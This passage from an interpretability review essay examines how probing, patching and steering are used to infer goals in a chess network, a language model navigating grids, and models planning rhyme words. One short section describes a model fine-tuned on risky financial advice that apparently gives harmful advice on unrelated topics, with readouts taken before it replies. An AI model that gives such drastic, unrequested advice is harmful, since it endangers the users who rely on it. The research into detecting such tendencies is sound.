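where p is the move's probability. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. They compared this with the most influential other square in each puzzle, leaving out the first move's target and the square they had altered. Patching that square lowered the log-odds by only 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

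They also found one way this information reaches the current decision. An attention head in layer 12, called L12H12, often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Zeroing the one attention entry that controls this transfer lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, the drop from zeroing the single entry was below 1.5, so the network probably has other routes as well.

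A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The choice of puzzles helped the probe's accuracy, because each puzzle has one forced line that the network plays correctly. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Probes could read the seventh move only weakly, though better than in a random network. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it evaluates where each line leads. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*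 (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that Leela processes tactical considerations in parallel.

Cruz cautions that these results can't establish whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. Either way, its representations of future moves affect its choice. But a network could represent "rook to h4" without having worked out that the move wins and ends the game.

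### Reading a move from every layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to study how the network's preferred move changes from layer to layer. Each layer adds its results to the activations it receives and then rescales the sum. For example, they read the network's preference after layer 10 by setting the additions from layers 11 to 14 to zero, keeping the rescaling, and passing the result to the policy head.

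This readout involves no extra training. A probe trained to reproduce the network's final move would tend to hide cases where an earlier layer favours a different move.

The intermediate readouts also play recognisable chess. In a tournament between them, the rating rose from 351 before the first layer to 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10 and 1,670 after layer 13. The full network was rated 2,268.

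Sometimes, though, a weaker readout finds a winning move that the full network misses. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move is the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They applied filters similar to Jenner and colleagues' and required the network to find the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

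In one of them, giving up a rook wins the opponent's queen. The last column of the table shows the value head's estimate of the player's chance of winning after each move:

| Move | After layer 10 | After layer 13 | Final output | Chance of winning after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes on g7 | 82.7% | 50.8% | 31.6% | 99.5% |
| King to f1 | 0.3% | 30.4% | 53.0% | 0.9% |
| Queen takes on a7 | 14.9% | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

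The network ends up choosing a quiet king move that loses, which is typical of the forgotten puzzles. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network chooses a quiet move instead.

However, an intermediate layer can pick the right move for a poor reason. In this puzzle, the rook capture already had a probability of 53% after layer 0, well before the layers in which the third move's square becomes important. Early layers tend to favour captures, and 77.9% of the solutions to the forgotten puzzles begin with one. With so many layers, some will also be right by luck. So the network may never have worked out the solution to a forgotten puzzle.

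### Look-ahead that loses out

Sandmann and colleagues ran Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles to find out whether look-ahead had failed. Patching produced the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 85.9% of the puzzles used for patching, disturbing the third move's square had a clearly larger effect than disturbing a random square usually did.

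They then tested whether the intermediate solutions depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still the top choice after layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 connection stopped the correct move from being the top choice in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% for cutting all the head's other connections. When they also cut a similar connection in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a control.

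These percentages are lower bounds because information can take other routes. They show that look-ahead supported the correct move in a good share of the 8,648 puzzles, though not necessarily all of them.

The clearest example is a puzzle in which a queen sacrifice on f1 forces checkmate. The network gave the sacrifice a probability of 88.3% after layer 12 but only 5.8% in its final output, which favored moving the queen to c8. Cutting the single L12H12 connection lowered the final probability of the sacrifice from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead was still making the sacrifice more likely, but later processing outweighed it.

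Much of the reversal happens in the last layer's feed-forward part. Just before it, the correct move still ranked first in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles. The last layer still helps overall, since it raises the network's rating by about 600 points and solves many puzzles that the layer before it gets wrong.

### A value head that finds the win one move late

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head estimates a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Sandmann and colleagues got these estimates by playing each move and running the network on the resulting position, so the estimates don't necessarily show that the network had identified its move as a mistake when choosing it.

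The value head also misses the win at the puzzle position, where its average estimates are 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the correct move is played, the estimated chance of winning rises to 75.6%. In the rook puzzle, it rises from 20.0% to 99.5%. So the two heads don't contradict each other about the same position, because the value head's estimate becomes more accurate only after the move that the policy head needed to find.

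Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the value head's estimates were consistent with the policy head's choices. If a player picks moves according to the probabilities π(m|s), the value of position s should be the average value of the positions that those moves lead to:

V(s) = Σ π(m|s) V(s after m).

For the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives an average chance of winning of 23.0%, close to the value head's 21.6%. The correct move contributes 12.8 percentage points of that 23.0%, because the policy head gives it an average probability of 16.9% and the chance of winning after it is about 75.7%. The value head's low estimates are therefore about right for a player who usually misses the winning move.

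### What search would have chosen

The full engine can correct these mistakes because its search evaluates positions after trying moves. At each step, it follows the move with the highest

Q + cP√N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result of exploring the move so far, measured as the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. P is the policy head's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c sets how much P matters.

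Suppose the search has tried the rook capture and the king move once each. With c at 1.745, the engine's default starting value, and leaving out its other adjustments, the rook capture scores 0.99 + 0.39 = 1.38 and the king move −0.90 + 0.65 = −0.25. The policy head favours the king move, but the evaluations quickly outweigh it. This is how often the engine played the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles:

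| Search limit, in positions | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from the full network | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Policy read after layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

The 0.0% follows from the definition of a forgotten puzzle. The rest of the table shows that the last layer makes these wins take longer to find, but the complete engine still finds nearly all of them, despite any preference the network may have for safe play.

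Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search with the settings used to generate the network's training data. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, the policy head's target would have strongly favoured the solution. They conclude that the error comes from the network rather than its training objective, and suggest that the network applied a learned pattern that works in ordinary games to positions where the pattern fails.

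This rules out the possibility that the network avoided the sacrifices because its training target disfavoured them. It doesn't show what the network learned to pursue, which can differ from what training rewarded. The maze mouse, for example, went to an empty corner even though its training didn't reward it for going there.

### Measuring and steering safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the habit was a preference for safe play. To measure it, they borrowed terms from Stockfish 8, an older version of a rival engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation by hand. Four of these terms score the safety of each king and the threats each side makes. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

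Δc(ℓ) = Σ π_ℓ(m) × [c(position after m) − c(position now)],

where c is one of the terms and π_ℓ(m) is the probability of move m when they read the policy at that layer. The result is the change in c to expect from a move chosen at that layer.

Suppose a quiet move would improve the player's king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice would reduce it by 30. If a layer gives the quiet move a probability of 25% and the sacrifice 75%, the expected change in king safety is −17.5 points. If a later layer reverses those probabilities, the expected change is +7.5 points.

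Across 10,000 positions from games between computers, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift caused the forgotten puzzles, the researchers steered the network. They calculated which small change in a layer's activations would most increase one of these preferences in the final output, averaged it over squares and over positions from the computer games, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a single direction v. They then multiplied v by the average length of the activations at that layer and by a strength α, which could be negative, and added the result to the activations at every square.

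The best setting, α = −0.5 at layer 13, reduced the network's preference for limiting the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues chose it using a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. They then applied it to the forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that appeared in both sets, and it recovered 71.7% of them. On the broader set, random directions helped far less, even when the researchers tuned their strength in the same way.

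This is good evidence that safety-related processing affects the choice, but the edit is broad. It moves every square's activations by half their typical length, and with it the network also solved 34.4% of the broader set's puzzles that no layer had solved before. The published figures imply that these make up nearly half of the 519 newly solved puzzles. So besides recovering solutions that the last layer had suppressed, steering made the network more aggressive in positions where aggression is usually right. The network also failed 129 puzzles in the same set that it had previously solved.

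Other results support the researchers' explanation more specifically. In the broader set, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The researchers also tested whether the term for opponent threats was merely a stand-in for captures, checks and sacrifices. Terms more closely associated with such moves tended to steer better, but the opponent-threat term worked much better than its association with them predicted.

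Steering at layer 2 gave similar results. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, the probability of the correct move changed little through the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in that move's log-odds came in the last layer. Steering this early therefore worked mainly by weakening the final reversal.

The Stockfish terms may not match anything the network itself represents, and they describe the position after only one move. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge this, and they do not explain how the network implements its preference for safety. They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks but ran their causal tests on only one.

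### Trying to win and making mistakes, or also trying to stay safe?

Someone who read only the look-ahead or only the value head's estimates after each move would expect the network to play the winning line, which is the wrong prediction in most forgotten puzzles. The value estimates would also suggest that its objective is to win. The late layers suggest that the network is trying to stay safe, but sacrifices feature in 26% of the puzzles it solves in the broader set, so someone who relied on those layers alone would wrongly expect it to avoid sacrifices.

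One way to reconcile these signals is to say that the network is trying to win but underestimates some sacrifices. Giving up a queen usually loses, so a general tendency against it would help in most games. Another is to say that safety is part of what the network's choices serve, so that it sometimes gives up a win to avoid risk. We can write both as a score for each move,

score(m) = W(m) + kS(m),

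where W is the network's estimate of its chance of winning when it chooses, S is how safe the move is, and k is the weight it puts on safety. If the network only makes mistakes, k is 0 and W is too low for some sacrifices. If it also has a preference for safety, k is greater than 0.

A fixed preference for safety alone does not easily explain the network's choice in the rook puzzle. If W had been accurate, the network would have given up a 99.5% chance of winning for a 0.9% chance. A preference that strong would stop it from making most sacrifices, yet it finds many. Its estimate of the win was probably also wrong, or its preference for safety varies from position to position.

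The value head's estimates support the same conclusion. It was trained on games in which search chose the moves, and search would usually have found these wins. If the network's shared layers had made the win clear, the value head should have given a high chance of winning at the puzzle position, but its average estimate was 21.6%. The value head may instead have learned to account for the policy head's mistakes, which would explain why its estimates match the policy's choices so well, though training on games played with search would have done little to teach it this.

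The best evidence that the network prefers safety comes from its look-ahead, because it sometimes represents the winning line, uses it to support the right move, and still plays a safer one. Steering also changes the choice in the expected direction. But both results could also occur if the network underestimates the sacrifice. It may represent the line but undervalue the final position, and steering may raise its estimate of the sacrifice instead of weakening a preference for safety.

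On balance, "trying to win, with a bias against some sacrifices" fits the evidence better. The bias still matters for predicting what the network will do, and in some positions it could amount to a preference. A milder form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains, because the same move can result from a mistaken planner or from a different reward. Looking inside the network has narrowed the possibilities but has not fully separated these two explanations.

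The comparison is limited because safety and winning nearly always conflict in the forgotten puzzles. Each puzzle has one clearly best line, and in the forgotten ones that line usually involves a sacrifice. Positions with several winning moves, some quiet and some risky, would show whether the network chooses safer moves when they also win. Choosing the quiet win wouldn't by itself establish a preference for safety, since a network that underestimated sacrifices would make the same choice.

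A more direct test would be to steer the network at layer 13 and read the value head at the puzzle position, before any move. The policy and value heads both use the later layers, so the edit could affect both. If the estimated chance of winning rose along with the probability of the sacrifice, steering would probably have corrected a misjudgement. If the network began to choose the sacrifice while its estimate stayed low, that would strengthen the case for a separate preference for safety.

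## A language model navigating a grid

The chess network's losing moves could have come from misjudged positions or from a preference for safety. Arghal and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity in a language model and tried to resolve it by decoding the model's representation of its surroundings. If a wrong move would have been right had that representation been accurate, the move isn't evidence that the model was pursuing a different goal.

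The agent in this study was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It received each grid as text, with one symbol per square, such as # for a wall, A for the agent and G for the goal. It was prompted to reach G in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from empty rooms to mazes without loops. The model had the whole grid in its prompt before every move, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything.

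### The pull of a useless key

The model made more mistakes on harder grids. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in empty rooms to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping start and goal, did not significantly change the model's average performance. This comparison could miss a preference for one corner, though, because if goals can be anywhere, rotating the grids moves about as many goals towards the favoured corner as away from it.

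Arghal and colleagues then added keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. But it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves headed towards the key. In a third set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

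They conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always suppress this association. That leaves at least three explanations:

- The model puts some value on having keys.
- It wrongly believes that it needs the key to reach the goal. The prompt for these grids encourages this mistake, because it explains locked doors and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open one.
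- It is distracted. The letter K and the instructions about keys make moves towards the key more likely, without the model aiming at anything there.

A strong desire for keys is unlikely, since the model left the key alone in 83% of runs without a door. A weak desire would look much like distraction. Even the 75% is hard to interpret without a comparison, because in open space about half of all moves bring the agent closer to any given object. One test would be to tell the model that the key is useless. The detours should then stop if a mistaken belief caused them, whereas an agent that valued keys would keep collecting them.

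### Decoding a map of the grid

Arghal and colleagues tested how much information about the grid is available just before the model starts to reason. They recorded activations at the last three tokens of the prompt. These tokens are formatting markers that are the same for every grid, so anything their activations encode about the grid must have come from earlier in the prompt.

Their probe takes the activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicts whether the square holds the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor, or the padding that fills smaller grids up to 15 × 15. Repeating this for every square produces a map. A non-linear probe with 1,024 hidden units classified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11 × 11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

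But the linear probe could hardly have succeeded. For each type of square, it calculates

score = w·h + ax + by + k,

where h stands for the activations, x and y are the square's coordinates, and w, a, b and k are fixed once the probe is trained. The activations add the same amount to the "goal" score of every square. The probe therefore can't raise that score on the left for one grid and on the right for another, however the model encodes positions. A linear probe that predicted the goal's row and column would be a fairer test.

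A second set of probes supports this. When Arghal and colleagues probed for the number of steps to the goal, which requires no coordinates, linear probes explained at least as much of the variation as non-linear ones. This distance is a value-like signal, because having fewer steps left means the agent is doing better by the standard in the prompt. However, the probes' estimates were off by about three steps on average, and the study doesn't show that the model uses the distance to choose its moves.

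The decoded maps were blurred. The non-linear probe labelled the true goal square correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the grid size, but it also labelled several nearby squares as the goal. Some of this blur probably comes from how the probe was trained. A grid has one goal square and perhaps 100 open ones, and Arghal and colleagues repeated the rarer types in the training data until all types were equally common. Suppose a square has a 2% chance of being the goal and is otherwise open. Repeating goal squares 100 times changes the odds from 2 to 98 into 200 to 98, so the probe would assign the square a 67% probability of being the goal.

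They took the square with the highest probability of being the goal as its predicted location, and did the same for the agent. On average, the predicted squares were less than two steps from the true ones, even on 15 × 15 grids, where two squares chosen at random would be about nine steps apart.

The maps' accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned, and the agent and the goal became harder to locate. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from describing the grid towards selecting the next move.

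### Judging moves by the decoded map

Arghal and colleagues checked whether each move would have been optimal if the decoded map were correct. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

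However, the true grid predicted the model's moves better than the map did. Averaged over grid sizes in the same way, 86.9% of moves were optimal on the true grid. If the model acted on the beliefs in the decoded map, the map should do better in cases where the two disagree. The published rates imply the following shares of all moves:

| Grid size | Optimal only on the decoded map | Optimal only on the true grid |
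|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 1.3% | 8.6% |
| 15 × 15 | 12.8% | 13.1% |

On the smallest grids, moves that only the true grid explains are more than six times as common as moves that only the map explains. On the largest grids, the two kinds of move are about equally common. So the model must have used more accurate information than the probe recovered, at least on small grids.

An inaccurate map can also make a mistake look reasonable by chance. In an open room, the goal usually lies diagonally from the agent, so two of the four moves are optimal. A map with the goal in a random place would make a wrong move look optimal nearly half the time. In a maze without loops, only one move is optimal from each square, so the figure would be closer to a quarter. The decoded maps did better, accounting for 88.4% of mistakes on grids with few walls and 37.4% in mazes. But the margin over chance is much smaller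 than the 57.9% suggests, and the explanation works worst in mazes, where the model makes the most mistakes.

The random map is only a rough comparison, because the decoded positions are usually close to the true ones. A better control would move the true positions by the same distances as the probe's errors, but in random directions, and count how many of the model's mistakes become optimal. The results would support the claim that the model was acting on a mistaken belief only if the decoded positions made more of its mistakes optimal than this control did.

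Arghal and colleagues also allowed for the blur by considering the 3, 5 or 10 most probable positions instead of one. The maps then explained more of the model's moves than the true grid did, but considering more positions also makes more moves count as optimal. If the goal is straight to the right in an open room, only "right" is optimal. If the goal might also be one square higher or lower, "up" and "down" can be optimal too, and only "left" still counts as a mistake.

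### Decoding ten moves at once

Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans by training a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from the activations at three tokens, either before or after the reasoning. The decoder predicts all ten moves at once. If it predicted them one at a time, it could use earlier predictions to guess later ones, and might produce a sensible route that the model had never encoded.

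The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.49% of the time after the model reasoned, compared with 41.5% before. It predicted longer sequences better before the model reasoned, getting the first five moves exactly right in 7.3% of cases. Guessing each of the five moves at random from four options would succeed about 0.1% of the time.

That baseline is too easy to beat, because agents often walk in straight lines. Suppose the decoder can read only the next move, with 41.5% accuracy, and repeats it five times. If the agent continues in the same direction 65% of the time, this would get all five moves right in

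0.415 × 0.65⁴ = 7.4%

of cases. Predicting all the moves at once doesn't rule this out, since every output can repeat the direction of the first. A comparison on routes with turns would show whether the activations encode more than a direction.

The decoder also misses information about the next move. By the end of its reasoning, the model usually assigns one move a probability close to 1, but the decoder still got the move wrong about a third of the time.

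### Editing what the probes can read

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information at the tokens where the probes found it by patching activations between pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in where the agent or the goal was. The two grids in each pair required different moves, and the model chose correctly in both. They replaced activations at layer 7, 15 or 23, either in the text of the grid or at the tokens the probes had used. None of the 456 attempts changed the model's move.

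Replacing the activations at all layers with those from a run on another grid changed the model's move, but only in the grid's text or at the token just before the action. These results are less informative than they might seem, because replacing every layer in the grid's text amounts to giving the model the other grid, and replacing every layer at the token before the action copies over the other run's answer.

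The model nearly always moved correctly on small grids, so it must use the goal's location somehow. The failed patches suggest that its choice doesn't depend on any single copy the researchers replaced.

Evidence from programming tasks offers a possible explanation. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write code for two to four operations in a given order, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads whose combined output encodes the next operation several tokens before the model starts writing it. When they inserted this output into the model as it worked on a program in another language, the model usually wrote the same operation there in that language's syntax.

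The encoding lasted for more tokens than the model could have carried it by passing it from one token to the next, because each transfer uses up a layer. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly computes its next step by rereading the task description. When they made a larger set of 250 heads read the description of a different task, the model switched to that task's operation about 94% of the time.

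If GPT-OSS-20B also rereads the grid whenever it needs to find G, editing the blurred map at the end of the prompt would change little, and the blur would be weak evidence of how accurately the model can locate the goal when it chooses a move.

Editing a location at one layer can work in other networks. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer that predicts taxi routes. Subtracting the vector for the taxi's intersection and adding the vector for another made the network choose the right move from the new intersection in 93.0% of 200 scenes, compared with 8.0% for random intersections. The experimenters tuned the strength of the edit on the same scenes, but the difference is large. The network has to compute the taxi's position from its moves because the input doesn't state it, which may make the position easier to edit than one that a model can look up in its prompt.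 *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that patching middle layers shifted language models' answers on spatial tasks, although it describes the representations as fragile.

The model may not store a complete map. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026), models answered questions about relationships such as family trees. They stored the stated relationships mainly as separate links and combined them when needed, instead of placing everyone in one coordinate system. Replacing one name's activations at every layer made the models reason as if someone else held that place in the family. If the model treats grids similarly, a probe used to reconstruct the whole grid from three tokens may miss much of what the model can work out later.

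### When beliefs and actions come apart

Judging a move by the decoded map assumes that the model would act well on accurate beliefs. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that language models often don't. They had three models, including GPT-OSS-20B, play games against opponents whose strategies the models had to infer. In repeated two-player games, the best response to the opponent strategy decoded by a probe would have outperformed the model's own play about 95% of the time. In poker, steering GPT-OSS-20B towards believing that an opponent held a better card moved its actions in the expected direction about as often as chance.

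Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the grid study, looked for this gap in navigation in a follow-up, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They used the same model on a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. They used the model's moves to infer how much it valued each state, and measured how much expected value each move lost compared with the best move under the decoded belief. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the probe's accuracy in finding the agent's exact square fell from 34.8% to 13.1%.

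Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs. But their measure, how much value an action gives up according to those beliefs, can also fall just because the beliefs become less certain. Suppose the model is certain it is on a square where going right is worth 4 and going left is worth 0. Going left then gives up 4. If the model thinks it is equally likely to be on a square where those values are reversed, both moves are worth 2 on average, and going left gives up nothing.

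The inferred values are also weak evidence of the model's objective. They predicted only 45.2% of its moves in new states after reasoning. In a separate experiment with four rooms, the researchers fitted values to the activations using either the model's own moves or optimal moves. Accuracy was 45.4% with the model's moves and 96.0% with optimal moves. The same activations can therefore yield a value function that fits the assigned task but doesn't describe the model's choices. In both cases, the preferences came from the moves the researchers supplied, and the activations only identified the states.

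In three cases, the model moved into a wall although it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. It may not have retrieved that information when it chose the move, so these cases don't show that hitting the wall was its goal.

The model's written reasoning influenced its moves much more than most edits to its activations did. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, then made the model choose a move immediately. On average, it gave the move associated with the reasoning a probability of about 60% to 67%, and the move associated with the prompt only 13% to 17%. Adding one sentence that recommended the model's second choice usually made it switch, even when it had strongly favoured its first.

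By contrast, steering the activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing all the activations over those tokens at one layer produced it in 20.8%. The researchers chose this site because a probe could read how settled the model's decision was, which is different from reading which move it had chosen. They caution that the activations may matter in ways their edits didn't test.

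*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) found a similar pattern in models that had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Without reasoning, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempted moves broke the rule. Giving it an accurate table of which files were locked reduced this to 32%, while letting it reason reduced it to 6%. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning written for a version in which a locked file was unlocked, it moved that file in 43 of 114 cases, compared with none when it used its own reasoning.

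### A goal that came from the prompt

In the map experiments, the instruction was always to go to G, and the probe learned to find the square marked G. The same probe might also find that square in a model that was trying to avoid it. To help show what the probe tracks, the prompt could, for example, tell the model to go to a square marked B and stay away from G. The probe would be tracking a symbol if it still picked out G, and the assigned target if it picked out B.

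Even then, researchers would have recovered a goal that they had supplied in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues' results provide little evidence about goals of its own that a model brings to a task. The model's tendency to move toward the useless key may be a sign of such a goal, but their map probe had no category for keys, so it couldn't show how the model represented them.

Sen Sharma and colleagues took a small step in that direction. They applied their method to a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, and that also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In one example, a user wrote that she was fed up with her husband and asked what to do. Before the model replied, the readout from the fine-tuned model described advising drastic action, such as ending the relationship, while the readout from the original model described more benign advice. The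 user hadn't asked for drastic advice, so this tendency came from the model's training. But the evidence consists of selected examples, and the readouts didn't always match the replies. They also describe the advice the model was about to give, which could serve many objectives.

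## Planned rhyme words in language models

In the grid experiments, the prompt named the goal, so a probe that located G may only have detected the letter in the prompt. In a rhyming couplet, the prompt sets a requirement and the model has to find a word that meets it. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, explains that if the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and also make sense after the first. Ending on "rabbit" would do both. But a language model writes one token at a time, and if it starts the second line without regard for the ending, it may have no natural way to end on "rabbit".

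A model could improvise, writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Or it could plan, choosing the last word early and writing towards it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide planning into two parts:

- Forward planning: a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word, with at least one other token in between.
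- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for the later one.

A model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from producing "Austin" two words later, this is forward planning. It probably isn't backward planning, since the word in between would be "is" whatever the capital was. "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" requires backward planning, because the model has to represent "accountant" to choose "an" over "a".

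Backward planning is more useful for inferring an objective because it shows that the model chooses some words to set up a later one.

### Rabbit, habit and green

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, completes the carrot couplet. They expected the model to improvise.

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of Claude's feed-forward layers. The transcoder uses 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of them correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. After Claude wrote the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", the researchers traced "rabbit" back to the features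 that had promoted it.

Claude began planning the rhyme at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Features at the end of "grab it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later promoted "rabbit" as the last word. They also helped produce "like" in the middle of the line by activating features that usually come before comparisons.

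This trace describes the transcoder, which imitates Claude imperfectly, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude dropped the comparison to a rabbit and wrote that the man's hunger "was a powerful habit". They then suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the last word only when done at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active nowhere else, so suppressing them elsewhere could hardly have had an effect, but that doesn't explain why injecting "green" elsewhere also failed to change the word.

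In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting either "rabbit" or "green" led Claude to end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem begins with the moon casting its "gentle light", and without an injection Claude ended the second line with "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Both lines lead up to their new endings, as expected if Claude plans backward from the final word.

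Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other poems, either the transcoder missed the features or Claude didn't plan. They report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are a biased sample of successes. The couplet therefore shows that Claude can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

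### Does the rest of the line fit the new rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3, a family of open models, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with sentences like the one about the accountant. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model correctly wrote "an" more than 80% of the time. Its activations contained features for the upcoming noun, and switching these off made "an" less likely. In sentences the models had got wrong, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, whereas multiplying randomly chosen features did not.

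When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while holding all other features fixed, the effect on "an" became much weaker. The features for "accountant" therefore work mainly through intermediate features, such as ones that promote "an". If they raised "an" directly because the two words have similar representations, the effect should have stayed about as strong. This is good evidence of backward planning, although the model is preparing for a word only one step away.

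Couplets require models to plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had each model complete the couplets. They then edited the rhyme features at the end of the first line, multiplying those for the original sound by −3 and those for a new sound by 7. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly high given that even the largest model rhymed only about 60% of the time without the edit. Smaller models switched less often.

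The edits also changed the middle of the line, and in the larger models they changed it more than ordinary random sampling does. To test whether the new words suited the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen took the lines written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the model finish them while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the changed wording didn't make it more likely.

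Tracing the features suggests that these models usually begin the second line with little planning and pick up the rhyming sound only near its end. At that point, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active and direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it finds the sound. A sound picked up this late can shape only the last few words.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the Plan?* after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten rhyming sounds and computed steering vectors for 20 pairs of them, using first lines that ended in each sound. One of their couplets begins "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Google's Gemma 2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden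 light".

In a test of backward planning, the model receives only the second line of a couplet, without its last word, and fills in that word. After "Soaring above bathed in a golden", for example, "light" is an obvious choice even without the first line. Every model filled in a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would explain. When the line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models filled in that rhyme nearly as often as they filled in the original rhyme for unsteered lines.

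Both groups tested Qwen-3, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement. Their methods differ in two ways that might:

- Maar and colleagues added a vector that captures every average difference between two sounds. Hanna and Ameisen edited only features that a set of rules had picked out as rhyme features, and they say these rules miss a fair number.
- Maar and colleagues measured whether a line points to its rhyme more than chance would. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether it does so better than a line written for a different rhyme, with the first line still visible and the steering still on. A rhyming sound has dozens of words, and one of them may fit almost any line, which makes an improvement hard to detect.

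Running both tests on the same steered lines would show which difference matters. The evidence so far supports short-range preparation in open models better than it supports planning a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen found features in the larger Qwen models that seem to prepare short phrases, such as "in the night" for "night". When they amplified these features as the models continued children's stories, at best 10% of the results contained the word, made sense and had a suitable lead-in.

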